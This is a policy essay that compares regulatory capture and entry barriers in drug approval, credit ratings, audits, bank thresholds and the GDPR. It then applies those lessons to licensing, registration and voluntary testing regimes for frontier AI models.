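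Unlike a company hiring an auditor, a drug company can't choose its reviewer, and it pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The dispute is mostly about the deadlines. Supporters can point to a study by Philipson and colleagues, which Mulligan cites. It found that the 1992 reforms greatly benefited consumers and innovators with minimal loss of safety. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Carpenter traces flaws in the review system to legislation that began with the 1992 Act. In work published that year, he and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the result. Some critics, including the physician Marcia Angell, would abolish the fees. Carpenter would keep the money but call it a tax and end its contractual link to the agency's performance.

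Congress introduced fees for generic drug applications in 2012, but the median approval time still rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan suggests that faster reviews of new drugs benefited companies, patients and the FDA, whereas faster reviews of generics took money from companies whose patents had expired. If so, fees are likely to speed up a regulator mainly where established companies want faster reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues found that the 1992 Act, which introduced fees for new drugs, left early entrants' advantage over later ones unchanged.

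### What approval missed in Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people, so they can easily miss a modest increase in a common event such as heart attacks. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter has written that Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may also have swayed FDA officials to approve the drug despite early safety signals. Officials' familiarity with a company can speed up a review, but it can also make them less sceptical.

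In 2000 a trial sponsored by Merck recorded several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA could refuse a new drug, but it had much less power over one already on sale and could not simply dictate the wording of its label. The Vioxx label did not include information about the heart attacks until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another of its trials found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo.

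Merck stopped selling Vioxx because of its own data, but outsiders learned much of what had gone wrong from an FDA dissenter and from lawsuits. In November 2004 David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and that his superiors had pressed him to change his conclusions. FDA managers disputed his account. Thousands of patients and families sued Merck, which agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. The lawsuits forced Merck to hand over internal documents, and researchers who had consulted for the plaintiffs used the documents to show that academics had signed papers drafted by Merck's staff or contractors. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new studies and safety warnings for drugs already on sale.

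In 2006 the FDA reversed its long-standing position and declared that its approval of a drug's label overrode state-law claims that the label's warnings were inadequate. Carpenter says this made the agency look "inconsistent and obsequious". In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that patients could still sue the makers of brand-name drugs. Two years later it barred such claims against generic makers, because federal law requires them to copy the brand's label. The Act that opened the market to generic competitors thus had the side effect of removing one check on the drugs that fill most prescriptions.

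### Separating the veto from the barrier

The public gained power in 1962 because the FDA no longer had to make its case against a drug within 60 days, and because the FDA, rather than the companies, defined adequate proof. The original bill shows that Congress could have made both changes without giving up on competition. Incumbents' protection came mostly from the cost of producing the proof, the delay, and the advantage of being known to the agency or first to treat a disease.

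The Hatch-Waxman Act removed much of the protection that the 1962 law gave established companies against copies of existing drugs. It did so without weakening the FDA's veto, by letting other companies rely on existing proof of safety and effectiveness. This is harder to do for new compounds, because each needs its own trials. That requirement favours large companies, but exempting small ones would bring back the danger that led to the 1962 law.

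## Credit ratings, company audits and bank size limits

Drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews but can't choose the reviewer. American financial law has often let companies do both, because it gives legal weight to the opinions of private firms they hire. Congress tried to fix this for company audits in 2002 and for credit ratings in 2006 and 2010. It has also used size limits to exempt smaller companies and banks from some rules, and has raised those limits after companies complained about them.

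### Ratings that borrowers pay for

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, barred banks from holding bonds rated speculative, according to Carrier Management (2013). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, began using ratings in its rules and accepted only those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Brokers, for example, could hold less capital against bonds that these agencies rated highly. Borrowers now needed the agencies' ratings whether or not investors trusted them. The SEC recognised four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers had reduced the number to three again by 2000.

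Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds. Everyone could then see the ratings for free, but an issuer that disliked its grade could take its business to another agency. This mattered less for ordinary company bonds, because each agency had thousands of clients and could afford to lose one. It mattered more for mortgage securities, which pay investors from the repayments on a bundle of home loans. A few investment banks created most of these securities and could ask several agencies for preliminary grades before choosing one.

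Shopping around in this way inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently estimate the quality of a security, and each makes a random error with an average of zero and a typical size of σ. The issuer hires the most generous one. If the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ follow a normal distribution, the expected error in the published rating is

E[max(e₁, e₂, e₃)] ≈ 0.85σ

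More complicated securities are likely to have a larger σ, so their published ratings will overstate their quality more. An agency that keeps losing business also has a reason to relax its standards, which inflates ratings further.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, blamed the rating agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds. It found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade. The journalists Bethany McLean and Joe Nocera, whom *Big Three (credit rating agencies)* quotes, partly blamed "a hunger for big fees and market share". Besides the payment arrangement, another cause was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

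### Two repairs that left the payer in place

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's informal selection of rating agencies with a registration process and let the SEC inspect registered agencies. It requires the SEC to report to Congress every year on competition and conflicts of interest, but forbids it to regulate how agencies reach their ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, added yearly examinations of every registered agency, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Issues Annual Report on Credit Rating Agencies* (2015) explains. It also told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

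New agencies entered, and ten had registered by the end of 2012. But the three largest still issued 96.5 per cent of outstanding ratings then, down from 98.8 per cent at the end of 2007, according to Carrier Management. Their share of the industry's revenue rose slightly between 2011 and 2012, to 94.7 per cent. By the end of 2018, S&P had 49.5 per cent of outstanding ratings, Moody's 32.3 per cent and Fitch 13.5 per cent, according to the Jim Hamilton blog (2020). Their combined share had fallen by about 3.5 percentage points in eleven years.

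That total understates competition in some markets, because government bonds account for a large share of all ratings and newcomers have concentrated elsewhere. *Fitch Holds Lead in ABS Ratings, Kroll Loses Ground* (Bancroft, 2025) reports that five agencies share the market for residential mortgage securities fairly widely, while the three established agencies still dominate securities backed by vehicle and business finance.

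Investors' own rules help to explain why the three agencies kept so much of the market. CalPERS, the country's largest public pension fund, accepts only their ratings in several of its investment programmes, according to the newsletter Open Banker, which estimates that similar restrictions at state pension funds affect more than $1 trillion. The SEC recognised the three agencies in 1975, and other institutions wrote the same names into their policies. Congress could remove the agencies' federal privilege, but it could not remove all of those policies.

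Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. In 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign an agency to rate each new mortgage security, so that the issuer would pay but could not choose. The final Dodd-Frank Act called for a study instead, and the SEC never created the board. Laws that let AI developers hire their own auditors would create the same conflict of interest.

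Dodd-Frank removed an exemption that had protected credit rating agencies from certain lawsuits over ratings printed in the official documents for new bonds. The agencies then refused to let issuers print their ratings there. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many loan-backed bonds, so sales of those bonds were about to stop. Within days the SEC promised not to act against issuers that left the ratings out, and it later extended the promise indefinitely. The new liability remained law but had little practical effect. The largest penalties for crisis-era ratings came from settlements with the Justice Department and the states, in which S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017.

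### An overseer for auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, but the company pays them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Until then, the accounting profession had largely policed itself.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still lets companies pay their auditors, but independent directors must hire them, rather than the executives whose accounts they check. It also bans auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work, sets their standards and can punish them. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) by the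 Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Public companies fund most of the PCAOB through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value. They can't choose the inspector or withhold the money after a bad report.

The PCAOB, which oversees auditors, has weaknesses too. In 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners over a scheme to leak confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million the next year to settle SEC charges over the leaks and over cheating on training exams. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC, but that provision was dropped in the Senate.

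Sarbanes-Oxley did not reverse the concentration of the audit market. Mergers had reduced eight large firms to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse in 2002 left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. GAO found in 2008 that these four audited 98 per cent of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. The act's ban on consulting for audit clients can narrow the choice further, because a firm that advises a company often can't audit it as well. Concentration also makes the firms harder to punish. In 2005 prosecutors agreed not to try KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters, in return for $456 million and other conditions. A conviction might have destroyed KPMG and left only three large firms.

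### What the audit rule costs by size

The most expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley is Section 404. It requires managers to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces figures GAO collected in 2006 on audit fees by company size, including the total fee for the audit.

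| Market value of company | Median audit fee per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| $75 million or less | $1.14 |
| $75–250 million | $0.56 |
| $250–500 million | $0.40 |
| $500–700 million | $0.30 |
| $700 million–$1 billion | $0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | $0.13 |

The smallest companies spent almost nine times as large a share of their revenue on audit fees as the largest. Not all of that gap comes from Section 404, since any audit has some fixed costs. GAO's 2025 report better isolates the rule's effect by following 98 companies that lost their exemption from Section 404(b). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it. The findings can't be generalized to all companies, but other studies also found increases.

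Small companies won relief from Section 404(b) in steps. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. SEC staff then studied companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, as Claims Journal (2011) reported. Congress nevertheless passed the JOBS Act in 2012, which exempts newly listed companies for up to five years if their annual revenue stays below a limit, now $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. Some of these companies had a good case. A biotechnology company, for example, may have valuable shares and almost no sales for years, and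 one told the SEC that the exemption would free about $1 million for research.

The cost to investors is harder to establish. According to GAO, exempt companies issued 62 per cent of all restatements, or corrections to published accounts, in 2023, although they make up about half of public companies. But exempt companies tend to be younger and smaller, and might make more mistakes under any rule. In SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, the rate of serious corrections was 4 per cent a year among newly listed companies with the JOBS Act exemption, 2.5 per cent among other small exempt companies, and 2.7 per cent among somewhat larger companies that had to have the audit.

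The audit also misses many problems. A 2023 study that GAO reviewed looked at audited companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of bad internal controls at 34 per cent of them. At the other 66 per cent, auditors approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

### Companies that stop growing at the line

If a rule applies above a certain size, some companies will stay just below it. Economists call this bunching, and they can use it to estimate what a rule costs without asking companies, which have a reason to exaggerate. The logic is

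B ≈ n × Δ

B is the number of extra companies just below the threshold, n is the number of companies normally expected near it per million dollars of float, and Δ is the most float, in millions of dollars, that any company gives up to stay below it. Suppose 10 companies would normally fall within each million dollars of float, and 30 extra companies sit just under $75 million. They must have come from the next $3 million, so a company that would have reached $78 million chose to give up $3 million of float to avoid the rule. A company can do this by borrowing money instead of selling shares, and the benefit it loses gives an estimate of the rule's cost.

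*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) applied this method to disclosure and governance rules and found significant bunching at several thresholds. The working paper put their total cost at 4.1 per cent of market value for the median public company. The published version concentrates on three rules and estimates that each costs at least 1.2 per cent. The costs did more to keep private companies from listing than to drive listed companies away, probably because much of the cost comes when a company first lists. But they explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American public companies.

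### Did Dodd-Frank hurt small banks?

Dodd-Frank set a similar threshold for banks. Those with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter rules on capital and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds for withdrawals), as well as stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) found that banks clustered just below Dodd-Frank's thresholds, and estimated that the law's costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

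This result concerns banks near the size limits, which are much larger than a typical local bank. The evidence for Peltzman's claim that the law drove out many small banks is mixed. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the 2010 law can't explain the whole decline. The number of new banks founded each year did collapse, from more than 100 before the crisis to almost none. Two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated that at least 75 per cent of this fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking less profitable. Their method has the same weakness as Peltzman's drug study, because it assumes that the relationships of earlier decades continued to hold. Even by their estimate, regulation could have caused up to a quarter of the fall, which would still be a real barrier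 to entry.

### The $250 billion line and Silicon Valley Bank

Banks that were over the law's $50 billion asset threshold but much smaller than the giants complained that it treated them as though they could bring down the economy. In 2015 Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged the Senate Banking Committee to raise the threshold, which his bank was approaching. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the central bank and a main bank supervisor, apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed then loosened its own requirements for many large banks in 2019.

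Inflation doesn't explain a change of that size. If the threshold had grown at the same rate as nominal US GDP, it would have reached about $69 billion by 2018.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021 without facing the stricter standards. When it became subject to them in 2021, it had a long transition period. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and its many uninsured depositors could lose money if it failed. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

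The Federal Reserve's own review, summarised in its *Key Takeaways*, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first. It also found that the 2019 changes and a shift in supervisory policy "impeded effective supervision". The Fed judged that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noting poor risk management. They found problems with its exposure to interest rates in three successive yearly examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, disputes the role of the 2018 law and instead blames inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises.

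An obvious weakness of the 2023 review was that Fed staff were judging the Fed. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's bank supervision, commissioned a new review from a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences. The Fed said the earlier review was rushed and limited in scope. But Bowman had voted for the 2019 loosening, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the firm "appears to be deeply connected" to Randal Quarles, the Fed official who designed the loosening.

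The firm's initial findings, in September 2026, blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. So far the firm has mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews and left its new evidence for later (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Both reviews found that supervisors acted too slowly, but they differ on whether the Fed's own policy had encouraged them to hesitate. Officials with a stake in the answer commissioned both reviews, so neither settles the question.

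### Raising the lines again

The Fed now plans to raise its asset thresholds again. Its rules currently tighten at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. It is considering raising the lowest threshold to about $150 billion for some requirements and the highest to about $1 trillion, according to Securities Times' *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, but Alvero and colleagues' finding suggests treating that figure with caution. As of December 1, 2026, the Fed was still drafting its proposal, which would also adjust fixed-dollar limits every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

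Regular adjustment is reasonable because a fixed dollar limit catches more banks as prices rise, even if their place in the economy hasn't changed. It would also remove one of the banks' better arguments for a larger one-off increase. AI laws that set their coverage by dollars of revenue will face the same pressure to raise their thresholds.

A separate OCC proposal from December 2025 goes much further and would raise the threshold for the agency's own stricter supervision of national banks from $50 billion to $700 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC's Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026). Only a handful of the largest banks would still face that supervision.

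Raising the size thresholds for stricter bank rules could increase competition in some ways and reduce it in others. One bank executive told Reuters that raising the $700 billion threshold would help large lenders compete with the country's four biggest consumer banks. But lawyers and analysts expect medium-sized banks to buy one another once a merger no longer triggers stricter rules. Critics of consolidation say customers would then have fewer banks to choose from, and the failure of a merged bank would do more damage.

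## Europe's privacy law and market concentration

Unlike the American rules on audits and bank supervision, the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes few exceptions for small companies. The law, which took effect on May 25, 2018, applies to a one-person app business as well as to Google, and to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Companies with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping unless they handle personal data regularly.

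Economists have measured the GDPR's effect on competition more directly than that of any other digital rule, partly because anyone can open a web page and record which companies' code it loads.

### Why size helps

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, which includes online identifiers such as cookies. Consent is one, but it counts only if people actively agree after learning what the data is for and who will receive it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

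Large companies should find it easier to get people's consent and to assure websites that they follow the law. People are more likely to say yes to a company they know, and a company with many services can ask once for all of them. A website also takes a legal risk when it passes visitors' data to a supplier, so its owner has to judge whether the supplier follows the law. Google can spread the cost of its lawyers over millions of customers and offer them all a standard contract. An unknown advertising company has to reassure each customer separately, and many won't bother to check whether it complies.

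### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside companies that place adverts on websites, count visitors or host videos. They started with the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and had 27,303 left after removing duplicates and sites that would not load. A program opened each home page as if from France and recorded every outside company the page contacted. They ran it 14 times between late May and early December 2018, starting just before the law took effect.

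A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of 15 per cent. To see whether large or small suppliers lost more, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's percentage share of all links between websites and suppliers, and N is the number of suppliers. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. In advertising, the largest category, it rose 25 per cent.

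The index can rise even when the largest supplier loses customers. Suppose one supplier serves 60 websites and four others serve 10 each, which gives an index of 4,000. If the large supplier then loses 6 websites and each small one loses 5, the large one has 54 of the remaining 74 links between websites and suppliers. Its share rises from 60 to 73 per cent, and the index rises to about 5,500.

Something similar happened to Google and Facebook. The proportion of sites using Facebook's tools fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent, but the company's share of all links rose from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent. Google's share of links rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Concentration fell among the other companies.

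By the end of 2018, the average number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to about where they started, though advertising remained about 6 per cent more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret, because the study had no comparison group and the use of suppliers was already growing by about 6 per cent a year. Regulators imposed no fines over these practices until the end of 2020, so websites had little reason to stay cautious. Johnson and colleagues then studied two later events that gave websites more reason to expect penalties, a revision of the advertising industry's consent standard in 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in 2021. Both times, sites dropped suppliers and concentration rose. This suggests that the effect faded in 2018 partly because enforcement was weak.

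The study gives little support to the idea that large companies gained because they could obtain consent more easily. Concentration rose by about as much on sites without a known consent tool as on sites with one. Website owners chose the suppliers, and few consent notices listed them. Legal assurance is a more plausible explanation, since concentration rose by 19 per cent among suppliers that probably used personal data and by 6 per cent among the rest. But Google may have had the better product, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

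Other studies suggest that the GDPR's effect on concentration depends on the market. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) reports that less popular websites lost more users than popular ones, and that some of this gap remained after 18 months. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found very little change between 2017 and 2020 in the concentration of companies that track people through mobile apps.

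### Apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals then fell by 47 per cent.

Their model explains how a privacy rule could do this. Let r be the revenue that a developer expects from a new app and C₀ the cost of creating it. Before the law, the developer goes ahead if r > C₀. The law raises the cost to C₁ and removes some revenue, Δ, for instance by restricting targeted adverts. The developer now goes ahead only if

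r − Δ > C₁

Suppose an app would cost €10,000 to create and should earn €12,000. If the law adds €1,500 to the cost and removes €1,000 of revenue, the developer expects to lose €500 and abandons the app. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so the abandoned apps include some that would have become popular. In the data, the number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

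Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left the store because of the law. Apps also leave for other reasons, such as Google's removal of low-quality ones. A survey of 650 German developers supports a smaller effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already quit, so it may understate the damage.

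The survey and the count of apps show that the law discouraged newcomers, which is usually good for companies already in a market, but neither shows that the largest developers gained.

### A right to complain

The GDPR also gave people outside these companies new powers over them. Anyone who believes an organisation has misused their data can complain to a national data protection authority, and can go to court if the authority does not update them for three months. They can also sue the organisation for compensation or ask a non-profit group to act for them.

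The best-known of these groups is noyb, short for "none of your business", which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded in 2017. On the day the law took effect, noyb filed complaints about Google's Android system, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that people do not consent freely if they must accept the use of their data to get a service. Meta, which owns the last three, argued that it didn't need consent for personalised adverts on Facebook and Instagram because they were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected that argument, and in January 2023 Ireland's authority announced fines of €390 million.

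An older complaint by Schrems, about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, had already led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down two transatlantic data agreements, in 2015 and 2020. In May 2023 the complaint ended in a €1.2 billion fine for Meta, then the largest under the GDPR. Two months later, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court ruled that competition authorities may consider breaches of privacy law when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance. The GDPR, which had helped the largest platforms against smaller suppliers, thus also gave competition officials a new argument against those platforms.

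Meta could afford the fines, as the €390 million was less than half of one per cent of its 2022 revenue. It first switched to another legal ground, and in November 2023 it began offering Europeans a choice between personalised adverts and a paid subscription, which noyb also challenged. Still, outsiders had forced one of the world's largest companies to defend and change the legal basis of its main business. The studies of websites in 2018 could not have detected this.

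### One regulator in the lead

When a company handles data across several EU countries, its lead regulator under the GDPR is the authority in the country where it has its main European office. This "one-stop shop" spares companies from answering to every national authority. But Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so one small country's regulator has had to lead most of the biggest cases. Johnson and colleagues report that in 2020, 21 of 30 national authorities told the EU's board of data protection regulators that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed.

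noyb's first complaints show how much the lead regulator mattered. France could handle the Android complaint itself, because Google's Irish office did not yet control the relevant decisions, and it fined Google €50 million within eight months. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to Ireland and took more than four and a half years. Ireland's draft decision accepted Meta's argument about contracts and proposed fining Facebook no more than €36 million for explaining its practices poorly. Other national authorities objected, and the European board overruled Ireland. Facebook's share of the final fine was €210 million.

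France also bypassed the one-stop shop by enforcing an older EU law on cookies, which has no lead regulator. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, then Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. Having headquarters in Ireland therefore slowed enforcement but did not prevent it. As in the telephone case, much of the pressure came from authorities other than the company's usual regulator.

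McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* says that differences between national authorities' procedures also hindered the system. A new EU regulation, in force since January 2026, sets common procedures and deadlines. The agreement behind it allows 15 months for most investigations and up to 12 more for complex ones. According to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, the regulation keeps the lead regulator and covers only cross-border cases that begin after April 2, 2027.

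### The digital simplification package

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029. One proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that the law no longer covered some data.

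The member states rejected that change when they agreed their position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They want to allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and to drop the consent requirement for some cookies, including those that measure a site's audience. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The campaign group EDRi, responding to an earlier draft in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), welcomed the removal of several of the most dangerous changes but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

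Easier rules on AI training could help small developers that can't cope with legal uncertainty. They would probably help Google and Meta more, because those companies already hold the data of billions of people.

The package could also weaken outsiders' access to information. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right to see their own data to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that they consider an abuse of that right, for example because the person wants the data for a purpose other than privacy. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

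### Would exempting small AI developers prevent this?

Exempting small developers would remove most of the problem that Janßen and colleagues describe, because a start-up would no longer face the extra cost before it had any revenue. It would do less to keep websites from dropping small suppliers. Websites dropped them to reduce their own legal risk, which an exemption for the suppliers would not have removed.

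The same could happen in AI if a law makes customers responsible for the systems they use. The EU's AI Act places some of its duties for high-risk systems on the organisations that use them as well as on their makers, though lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties. A hospital may choose a large developer with full safety documents over an exempt start-up with none. The start-up would then have to produce the documents anyway to win customers.

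Laws that place duties only on the largest developers carry less of this risk, because they create no new liability for customers. They could even help smaller competitors a little by raising only the leaders' costs. The GDPR also favoured large companies in a way most AI safety rules would not. It restricts the passing of personal data between companies, which hurts a chain of small advertising suppliers more than a company like Google that owns most of the chain. The 17 per cent rise in concentration is therefore a poor forecast for rules on frontier models, though it is a fair warning about rules that make customers liable for their suppliers.

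Lawmakers could reduce that danger by having a public body test small developers' models at low cost and publish the results to reassure customers. The FCC did something similar when it registered telephone equipment that met its standards.

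## Licences and release bans for frontier models

A public body that tests AI models also needs rules for what happens when a model fails. Lawmakers can choose from four main designs that give the government very different amounts of power, though people often call any of them "licensing".

| Design | What the developer must do | What happens if officials do nothing | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
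| Licence | Get approval before training or releasing a model | The model stays off the market | The developer |
| Registration | Tell an authority what it is building or selling | The developer goes ahead | Nobody |
| Blocking power | Obey any order that names its model | The developer goes ahead | The government |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may let officials test the model | The developer goes ahead | Nobody |

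An understaffed agency holds up every model if developers need a licence to release one, which hurts start-ups most, but lets a dangerous model through if it has only the power to block releases. American drug law moved from something close to a blocking power to a licence in 1962.

Some proposals, such as the 2025 Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, mix the designs. The bill would ban deployment of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer joins a federal testing programme and gives officials whatever they request, including training data and the model's weights (its trained parameters). LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the minimum fine at $1 million a day. Developers would not, at first, have to pass the tests. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki also calls for a plan recommending licensing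 requirements based on the results.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He wanted the rules to burden the leading companies and spare small ones. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, backed licences later that month, both for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's advocacy in 2023 with a federal government that now worries about overregulation and opposes state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

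OpenAI's request for a licensing system is what Stigler would have predicted from a market leader. Many critics suspected its motives, but their better arguments don't depend on motive. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because training gets cheaper every year, so capable models will spread beyond the licence holders, and people with bad intentions won't apply for a licence. They also argued that licensing would make the world depend on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one of them would affect everyone who used it.

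At the Brookings Institution, a think tank, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler similarly argued that licences would strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. He preferred a regulator that enforced general obligations, including a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), by Neel Guha and co-authors, compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and finds technical and institutional problems with all four. A licensing agency has to know what a safe model looks like before it can refuse an unsafe one, and most of the people who might know work for the developers, which is another case of information capture.

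Daniel Carpenter, whose work on the FDA runs through the drug case, examined the comparison with the AI researcher Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires certain experiments and makes the government's permission depend on the results. They see four poor fits with frontier AI:

- Regulators would struggle to say what the product is, since developers keep modifying a model and customers connect it to other software.
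- Nobody can yet put a probability on some of the worst harms, whereas a drug reviewer can compare rates of illness.
- Harm can spread from one system or person to others.
- Many organisations share the work of building and using a model, so a single applicant may not control the danger.

Carpenter and Ezell object to copying drug approval simplistically, but they do not rule it out permanently. They suggest that regulators could learn from lighter rules while tests improve. Carpenter's earlier model of drug review helps explain why copying it is difficult. In that model, waiting is useful because the drug stays the same while data accumulate. An AI model and the ways people misuse it may both change during the wait.

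### Voluntary reviews in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which adopted the voluntary design. It instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, and then a framework that lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). According to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), developers would give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

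Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, this rules out an FDA for AI, although a mandatory system would need the benchmark. The president had little choice about the disclaimer because, as Just Security points out, courts would quickly have stopped a permit scheme with no plausible basis in a statute.

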